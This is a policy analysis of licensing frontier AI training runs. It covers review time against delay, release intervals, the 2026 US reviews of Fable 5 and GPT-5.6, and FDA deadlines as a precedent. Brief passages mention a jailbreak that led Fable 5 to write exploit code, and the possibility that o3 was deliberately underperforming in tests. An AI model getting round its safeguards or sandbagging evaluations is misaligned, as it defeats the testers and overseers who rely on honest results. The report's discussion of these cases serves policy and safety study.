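# Review duration and the cost of delay in licensing frontier AI training

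## What would be reviewed, and how fast do developers move?

A training licence is permission that an AI developer would need before starting a training run above a set size. Governments already regulate new medicines and nuclear reactors in roughly this way. A company files an application, officials examine it, and the company cannot proceed until they approve it. Researchers and legislators have proposed the same for frontier training runs, which aim to produce models at least as capable as the best existing ones.

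Leading developers now release models every few weeks, and a review serious enough to end in a refusal may well take longer. How much this matters depends on what the authority would review, how early a developer could apply, and how often it would have to reapply.

### From data centre to release

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Smith, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, divides frontier model development into hardware, training and deployment. Splitting training in two and counting testing separately gives five steps, which are more useful for considering the timing of a review.

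The developer first decides how large the model will be and builds or rents a cluster of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of the planned training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips will carry out. Most licensing proposals define their threshold in this unit.

The next stage is pretraining. The model starts as a large set of random numbers, and training adjusts them over a vast body of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Researchers track progress with pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.

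Post-training turns the base model into a product. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants at this stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A developer can post-train one base model several times and sell the results as separate models, which matters for counting licences.

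Testing overlaps with all of this. Staff and sometimes outsiders measure what the model can do and try to provoke harmful behaviour from it (red-teaming). Release is the last step. Most leading developers offer access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, after which anyone can download and modify them.

A training licence applies between the first step and the second, but licences could apply at other stages too. Smith describes an arrangement in which Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, OpenAI would need another to train a model in one of them, and OpenAI would then apply for a third to offer the finished model to customers. Smith wouldn't leave everything to the last stage because some risks arise earlier. For example, a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before any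 customer has seen it.

In an early review, the reviewer has no model to test. The application can contain only plans, security arrangements, results from the previous model and forecasts for the next one. These forecasts are better than guesswork because pretraining loss is, according to Kaplan, a good predictor of how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a reviewer can't use loss to predict how much reinforcement learning will add, which can be a lot. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

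So it matters whether a licence covers pretraining only. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey, reports that treaty proposals differ on whether a compute threshold should count only pretraining or also compute for post-training and use. Leaving out post-training keeps the number of applications low, but it gives developers a reason to shift effort into the unlicensed stage. Lorica reports that Anthropic has raised this objection to limits on pretraining.

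### Who has proposed approval before training

The most detailed international scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by coalition authorities, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Frontier training runs would therefore be banned rather than reviewed. Only developers with smaller projects would have to wait for a decision, and the paper's outline of the approval system sets no deadline for one.

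Other international proposals set dates for steps other than the review of an application. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises it, would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which doesn't help a company that has its chips ready and is waiting for approval. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine licensing, export controls and hardware settings to stop any run above a critical size unless someone with authority approved it. The paper focuses more on the ability to stop runs than on how quickly they could be approved.

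In 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licensing for advanced models. Smith builds on it and considers which department might run such a system. He says speed may be the regulator's most important attribute, given how fast the field is progressing, but his article proposes no deadline for a decision.

More recent American proposals mostly try to control the pace of development by other means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out four options:

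- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of computing for serving outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for openly published safety research (perhaps 25%);
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some months after it finished training, with nine months as the best guess;
- a ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% existential risk per month, which outside assessors would enforce.

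Only the last of these resembles a licence. It would let a company advance when it had a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The nine months in the third option are a fixed waiting period that must pass regardless of what a reviewer finds. The outline gives no time limit for the assessors in the fourth option.

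Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that the companies adopt voluntary limits. In Kaplan's account, each laboratory would base its limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a milestone. A milestone is harder to plan around than a date, because nobody can say in advance when it will be reached.

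Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, list a revised FRONTIER Act and a new SAFE AI Act in Congress, and a report commissioned by California's governor. The report's proposals would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors, and to order emergency shutdowns. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for a law with risk assessments, audits, resident evaluators and speed limits. Amodei heads Anthropic, so this is a regulated party's preference. As summarized, none of these measures would require developers to apply for permission before each training run.

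The White House instead plans to vet frontier models before wide release, according to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026). The article also describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body to test them. Both reviews would happen after training, so a slow review would delay a finished model's release but not the training or any risks that came with it.

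As a group, the proposals to require approval before training are quite exact about what size of run needs permission but vague about how long the applicant would wait.

### Review time and delay

A long wait is not always a long delay. Review time runs from the filing of the application to the decision on it. Lead time is the time between the earliest date on which the developer could file and the date on which the run could otherwise start. Delay is the part of the review that postpones the run:

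delay = max(0, review time − lead time)

Suppose the review takes four months. If a developer can file three months before it could otherwise start its run, it loses one month. If it can't file until everything else is ready, it loses all four. If it can file five months ahead, it loses nothing. The formula doesn't go below zero because early approval does not make the chips arrive sooner.

The formula assumes that the developer files on the first possible day. A company that dawdles has itself to blame for the rest.

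Two regimes with identical review times can thus impose very different delays, depending largely on what the application must contain. If the authority asks only for the site, the planned compute and the security arrangements, a developer could file while the data centre is still being built. If it also asks for test results from the preceding model, reviewers get better evidence, but the developer cannot file until that model exists. The lead time then shrinks to the gap between the two models, which depends on how quickly developers move from one training run to another.

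### Release intervals and run lengths

Releases are the easiest part of the pace to observe. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). Together, the two companies averaged one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval between flagship releases fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

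These averages mix several product lines. Releases within Anthropic's Opus line were more evenly spaced. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, Opus 5 came out 57 days later on 24 July, and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after that on 22 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, 19 days later.

Google's intervals are harder to establish from the same kind of count. A table by the research group Epoch AI shows three Google models that set new highs among models without special training in reasoning, in September 2024, December 2024 and February 2025. They came 78 and 56 days apart. In the same table, two such Anthropic models came 124 days apart in 2024, so the field was slower then, and Google is probably faster now than its older intervals suggest. Within three days in early September 2026, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models, Meta and Google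 each released a model, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed some of the clustering to people returning from their summer holidays.

Releases reveal little about training runs, though, and public information on those is poor. The best available figure comes from a comment on the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), which puts outside estimates of the largest runs at three to four months. gw also infers that five to six months separated two OpenAI base models, one code-named Spud from about March 2026 and another that probably underlies GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures deserve only modest weight because gw is a pseudonymous outsider relying on chart labels and public remarks.

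OpenAI's own data suggest a similar order of magnitude. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 base models trained since GPT-3.5 (2022). That is about three a year. Some of the 13 may have been small, and OpenAI may have trained others that it left out.

If base models follow each other at intervals of five to six months and each training run lasts three to four, then one to three months pass between the end of one run and the start of the next. A developer that had to include tests of the finished base model in its application could apply at most one to three months before the next run was due to start. A four-month review would then delay that run by one to three months. The delay could be longer, because tests of a base model reveal only part of what post-training will bring out, and an authority might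 reasonably want to see the finished product. gw also thinks that OpenAI's runs may have overlapped, in which case there is no gap and all four months count as delay.

### The distance between competitors

Whether one month or three is a long time depends on how close the next developer is. The leading American companies are very close to each other. Amodei wrote in the essay announcing a voluntary six-week delay at Anthropic that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He had an interest in making six weeks sound like a sacrifice, but the scores support his claim. At the end of November 2026, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic and OpenAI level at 174 points each.

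A licensing system that covered all American developers equally would leave their ranking mostly unchanged, provided they all applied at similar points in their development cycles. If review delayed one company at a bad time but not its rivals, that company could lose the lead.

The gap between the United States and China is larger and less certain. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might need around six months to catch up. That estimate is now a year old. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that two Chinese models with published weights, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. They do not estimate the gap in months, and a model can be good enough for many paying customers while still being behind the frontier.

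Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If so, a delay would shrink the US lead by less than the length of the delay. Nobody has publicly measured how strong this effect is.

### Acceleration

All these intervals describe 2026, and the pace has been rising. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has taken the closest outside look at it. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. They reviewed internal data on staffing, computing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before on tasks with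 clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The benchmark analysis behind it yields 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the statistical method, and only 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could be interpreted in several ways.

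Still, the finding was strong enough for Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, to conclude that Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, acceleration counts as dramatic under the policy when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the increase.

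nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that was still running when METR published, that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, so another possible explanation is that each company sped up once, for the same reason, and Anthropic did so later. In that case, the pace has stepped up and may now hold steady. But if AI is accelerating the research, better models should speed it up further and the pace should keep rising. For an authority setting a deadline, the two explanations imply the same speed today but different speeds over 2027.

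OpenAI's loss figures have led to a similar dispute. Cotra and Denain calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did between 2022 and then. gw replies that two years of ordinary research happened to produce results at the same time, after a long period when OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining.

If METR's central estimate is right, a four-month review now spans as much progress as eight months did in 2024 or early 2025. The equivalent is a little over five months at the low end of METR's range and a year at the high end. Deadlines set in law do not shorten as research speeds up, so a review period that seemed short when a legislature chose it may seem long by the time the first application arrives.

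### How many licences a year

The number of applications turns on the question the treaty writers have left open, whether post-training counts.

If only new pretraining runs trigger a review, two or three licences a year is a fair working figure for OpenAI and for Anthropic. OpenAI's 13 base models in about four years suggest three a year, and gw's interval of five to six months suggests two or slightly more. Anthropic has published no comparable list, but it too seems to produce several models from one pretraining run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong reader dprkay (2026) noticed that two unnamed models in METR's chart share dates with public ones and took them for different versions of the same pretrained model.

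If large post-training runs also need a licence, flagship releases can serve as a rough count of those runs, assuming one run per release. OpenAI's six releases in 265 days come to about eight a year, and Anthropic's eight releases come to about eleven. If Anthropic kept to the 26-day interval between its releases in the second half of the year, it would reach 14 a year. The total number of licences also depends on whether a new base model's first post-training run shares a licence with its pretraining or needs its own.

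| Developer and pace | Pretraining only | Post-training too, first run shares the pretraining licence | Post-training too, every run licensed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–September 2026 | 2–3 | 8 | 10–11 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | 2–3 | 11 | 13–14 |
| Anthropic, second half of 2026 | 2–3 | 14 | 16–17 |

The proxy errs in both directions. Developers train models that they never release, and counting those would raise the numbers. But some flagships may be cheaper variants whose post-training would fall below any sensible threshold. Sol and Luna came out on the same day at half the previous price, and an authority might accept one application for both.

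The average number of applications under review at any moment equals the number filed per year multiplied by the review time in years. If reviews took four months and only pretraining needed a licence, each company would have at most one application pending on average, and a single specialised team could follow it from start to finish. If post-training also needed a licence, the average would be about three to six per company.

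Those applications also could not all proceed in parallel if each had to rely on tests of the previous model. Anthropic released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 sixty days apart. If the application for Opus 5.5 had required test results from the finished Opus 5, a four-month review would have more than doubled that interval, even without counting training time.

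## How long have governments taken to review frontier models so far?

There is no public case of a government deciding whether a frontier training run may start. The nearest precedents are reviews of already-trained models. Most of these reviews are American and date from the summer of 2026. The two US interventions with public dates lasted 18 and 12 days.

### From ninety days to thirty

Until 2026, the US government tested models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Department of Commerce, has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. By May 2026 it had similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

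Anthropic's Mythos strained this arrangement. The company announced the model in April but gave access only to the government and selected companies, because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. Nobody has reported a deadline for this process.

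In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the government licenses drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Officials drafted a milder executive order that would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Donald Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony while some invited executives were still on their way.

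Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China, and that the order "could have been a blocker". David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was his AI adviser until March, had phoned him to object, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models. Kahn, citing a Politico report, writes that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* adds that AI companies had called 90 days too burdensome for an industry that changes so fast. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

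Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with a 30-day window. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found that the window's length was the only substantive change from the draft. The companies had pushed for 14 days, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), so 30 days was a compromise. In the published accounts of the bargaining, nobody justifies a particular length by how long the tests take.

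Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that get it early. Public release comes after that, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. A model that went through the full process could therefore reach the public well over 30 days after officials first got access to it. Most press reports instead describe the window as 30 days before public release.

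The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still under development. The test concerns hacking, so the 30 days were not meant to cover everything a training licence might. An authority worried about biological weapons, or about a model escaping its developer's control, would need other tests and probably more time.

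The order also contains a clause that rules out using this part of it to create mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models, so the order can't serve as the basis for a training licence. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and a White House economic official had sought the clause.

### Eighteen days over one jailbreak

Ten days after the signing, the government intervened by a different means, export controls. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to trusted partners. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no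 reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later found that several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its product, and the government has not published its own account of the evidence.

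Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company spent the next 18 days. Its staff reviewed the report with officials and Amazon. They trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI researchers then tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, the government let a first group of US organisations, about 100 according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

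That is fast for a review that changed the product, but the question was unusually narrow. The reviewers had a finished model and one known technique to reproduce, and Anthropic had strong reason to hurry. Some of the time may also have gone to negotiation rather than testing. The directive was formally about foreign users, and when the controls ended it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to address that concern, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

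Fable 5 had also already been reviewed. In the weeks before its launch, groups including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Three days after the launch, the government suspended the model over a much narrower jailbreak, so weeks of testing had not given Anthropic an answer it could rely on. People still disagree about whether the testers had missed something important or officials overreacted.

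### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June, but began with a limited preview at the US government's request. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that about 20 partners got access to Sol, the strongest version, and that the government approved each one individually. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

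Those 12 days are the best available measurement of delay in a frontier model review, because OpenAI was ready to launch when they began. They are also a minimum, since the broad launch could not happen until the model was cleared. OpenAI's six flagship releases between January and September came an average of 44 days apart, so the hold lasted more than a quarter of the average interval.

The review took longer, but by an unknown amount. OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, but did not say when. To use the full 30 days before the first partners got access, officials would have needed the models by 27 May, six days before the order existed. They may have had them that early under the older CAISI agreement.

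Both companies disliked case-by-case reviews. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default, and Anthropic asked for a procedure set out in law, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. OpenAI has not given that as its reason for agreeing, but the argument is somewhat persuasive about timing, because a company that cooperates out of fear of export controls cannot realistically insist that a review end after 30 days.

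It would be hard to say when a review period had ended. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that the GPT-5.6 case left open when the period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when the period runs out. De Mooy prefers release by default.

### The unpublished framework and the Accord

The order gave officials 60 days to turn the 30-day offer into a working procedure. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they finished at about the deadline and went through the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, but refused to publish it. In September, a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) so that Congress could use it in writing a law. The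 framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

Days after Trump signed the order, the administration also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy suggests that the government should at least publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. No such figures exist. Fable 5.1 came out at the beginning of September, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Fable 5.1 Now On Claude for Government, Says Anthropic’s Teresa Carlson*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed within days. No review time has become public for either model, or for any frontier model released since.

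Release dates are only indirect evidence of how long reviews took. Anthropic's flagships came out closer together after June than before, so review did not visibly slow the company down. Officials may have worked quickly or let minor updates through without a full review, or Anthropic may have submitted its models early enough for the review to run alongside its own testing. If every flagship had received the full 30 days of review, submissions would have arrived 26 days apart on average, and officials would usually have received the next model before they finished reviewing the previous one.

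On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

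The original text had no firm deadlines. A meeting on 3 December added some, which The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports:

- By 31 December, each company is to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and publish a process for keeping its models out of computer systems they should not enter. Roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are due by the same date.
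- By 31 January 2027, each company's independent board committee is to have met, with minimum internal standards in place.

These deadlines all apply to the companies, and the reported terms set no deadline for any government decision. That could change, since the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

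### What testers manage in a few weeks

Thirty days is close to what some outside testers were already getting. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. In its report on o3, METR warned that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple software that let the model use tools and work in steps, and that it expected more effort to bring out better performance. Short tests therefore tend to underestimate what a model can do. They can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but failing to find such an ability is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

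The UK institute and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, gave a similar warning about their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. They said they had worked for a limited period with finite resources, and that more time or resources could have widened their findings. The test covered biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards, a wider range than the cyber benchmark in the 2026 order.

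Some testers have had much less time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. If that were typical, a 30-day review would miss dangerous capabilities that the 90 days in the May draft would catch. But this is one anonymous recollection about an old model, and testers now have better tools and can use AI to run them.

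Reviews can also be limited by gaps in access and expertise that more time would not fix. Kahn points out that CAISI's experts do not necessarily have access to classified information, or the advanced hacking skills found in parts of the national security establishment. METR had no access to o3's hidden reasoning, which might have shown whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research was the longest recent examination by outsiders. Although it did not aim to check whether a model was dangerous, it used much the same internal data and interviews that a reviewer would have to rely on to assess a model that did not exist yet.

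### Notification in Europe, filing in China

The EU AI Act sets a binding deadline for developers, who must notify the European Commission within two weeks after their model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute or after they learn that it will. The Act's preamble says developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission may therefore learn of a training run while it is still under way, but the developer does not need its approval or have to wait for a reply.

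Companies do wait for review in China, where since August 2023 any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and be filed with the internet regulator. Under the country's separate rules on algorithms, officials have 30 working days, or about six weeks, to register a complete filing. The whole process for a chatbot can take longer. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months.

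That is one company's experience from two years ago, when the procedure was new. Much of the assessment concerns politically sensitive answers, which officials can check by questioning the chatbot. Companies need the filing only to offer the service to the public, so they can train their next model while they wait.

### A run that has not started

Nearly everything that reviewers did in these cases required an existing model. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 until it complied, Anthropic compared Fable 5's output with weaker models' output, and CAISI tested the new classifier. Chinese officials question the chatbot under review. Reviewers of a training application would have less to test, which might shorten the review, but they would have to judge predictions, and none of these governments has published an example of doing that.

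A government can also approve a finished model for some users before others. The US government let about 20 organisations use GPT-5.6 and about 100 use Mythos 5 while it was still deciding about everyone else. During the 12 days, OpenAI earned some revenue from its model, learned how customers used it, and could keep developing the next one. An authority cannot approve a training run this way because the run has no customers. It could approve a smaller run or stop a large one at checkpoints, but until it approved at least that much, the chips reserved for the run would have to stand idle or do other work.

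Both American cases also ended in approval, so officials never had to write a refusal that could stand up in court, or keep a model off the market against a company that fought the decision. A refusal would probably take longer than 12 or 18 days, since officials would have to gather the evidence to support it.

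## Why did drug reviews take years, and what did deadlines change?

Drug regulators have routinely refused applications for long enough that researchers can study the results. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no binding deadline for its reviews. Since then it has had firm deadlines and more money to meet them. Researchers have compared the two periods to try to work out how much of a long review is necessary and whether reviewers make worse decisions when they have to hurry.

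### What happens to an application

The company's file describes the drug's chemistry and manufacture, its effects on the body and the results of its clinical trials. The timetable comes from *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, which the FDA negotiated with the drug industry. PDUFA is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the 1992 law that introduced the deadlines.

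The company meets FDA staff before it files, normally at least two months ahead, and they agree on what a complete application will contain. Once the application arrives, the FDA has 60 days to check that it is complete enough to review, and can turn it away if it isn't. By day 74, the agency tells the company about any problems it has spotted and when it plans to finish.

Specialists in medicine, statistics, chemistry and other fields then review their parts of the application, and inspectors may visit the factories. Around the middle of the review, the team meets, then phones the company to discuss the main problems. The specialists aim to finish their reports before a meeting with the company late in the review. Some drugs also go to an advisory committee of outside experts. The FDA then approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is wrong with the application.

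The review of a drug with a new active ingredient roughly follows this timeline, counted from the day the application arrives. Priority review is for drugs that promise a significant improvement on existing treatments.

| Step | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| FDA accepts the file or turns it away | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Letter on early problems and the planned timetable | Day 74 | Day 74 |
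| Specialists' reports finished, late meeting with the company (if there is no advisory committee) | Month 9 | Month 6 |
| Advisory committee, if there is one | Month 10 | Mid-month 7 |
| Decision | Month 12 | Month 8 |

The specialists' work takes the most time, about seven months in a standard review and four in a priority review. The completeness check lasts two months in both, and the final stage is only one month shorter for priority drugs. So most of the time the FDA saves under the shorter deadline has to come out of the time specialists spend reading the evidence.

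The FDA can extend the deadline by three months if the company sends in major new evidence, such as another safety study, but only once per round. It can also add three months if it discovers that the company's list left out a factory that needs inspecting.

Refusals add much more time. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the agency approved 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications from fiscal 2024 in the first round. The rate for standard applications had been as low as 50% for those from 2020. A company whose application is refused can fix the problems and apply again. The FDA then aims to decide within two months if the changes are small and within six if they are not. In fiscal 2024, 47 of the 53 resubmitted applications had the six-month target. A standard application for a drug with a new ingredient that is refused once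 therefore typically needs about 18 months of official review, plus the time the company takes to respond.

### The years before the application

Even a slow review is only part of the time it takes to bring a drug to market. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one in 2017, but the time from permission to start human testing until approval stayed at about eight years.

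If review time fell by more than two years and the total time from first human trial to approval did not change, the trials and the preparation of the file must have taken about two years longer. Faster reviews didn't necessarily cause this, since drugs also changed over those decades. But patients did not get drugs any sooner after the first human trial, even though the FDA was deciding much faster.

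An AI authority could produce the same result by accident. Suppose it promised to decide within two months but would not accept an application without six months of tests on the developer's previous model. The official review time would be two months, but the next training run could start as much as eight months after the previous model was ready for testing, which would reduce the developer's lead time. Whoever sets the deadline also needs to consider what the authority demands before it accepts an application.

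### Fees in exchange for deadlines

The FDA approved most new drugs within a few months in the 1950s, according to the Harvard Gazette (2008), but added steps after disasters such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. A 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe, and a 1962 law required them to show that it also worked.

By the late 1980s, the median review took 29 months, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. The FDA lacked the resources to keep up with its workload. More than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, and almost 60% had been on sale there for over a year before the FDA approved them. MPR News' *FDA approves drugs faster than ever but relies on weaker evidence* (2020) reports a somewhat longer median of 2.8 years for 1986 to 1992, from Darrow's study.

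The 1992 Act was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay the FDA fees to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide most applications by a deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gives the original deadlines as six months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard drugs. After Congress renewed the Act in 1997, the standard deadline fell to 10 months.

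These clocks start at different points. For a new version of a known drug, the 10- or six-month clock starts when the file arrives. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures for Fiscal Years 2013 Through 2017* moved the start to the end of the 60-day completeness check, so a "10-month" review takes a year. For a resubmitted application, the clock starts when the new file arrives, so the time the company spent fixing its application doesn't count.

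The FDA aims to meet the deadline for 90% of applications in each category, and either an approval or a refusal counts as meeting it. If the agency is late, the drug stays off the market and the agency bears the penalty. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explained in 2008 that no law forces the FDA to decide on time, but Congress considers the agency's record when renewing the fees. The fees then covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on new drug reviews each year.

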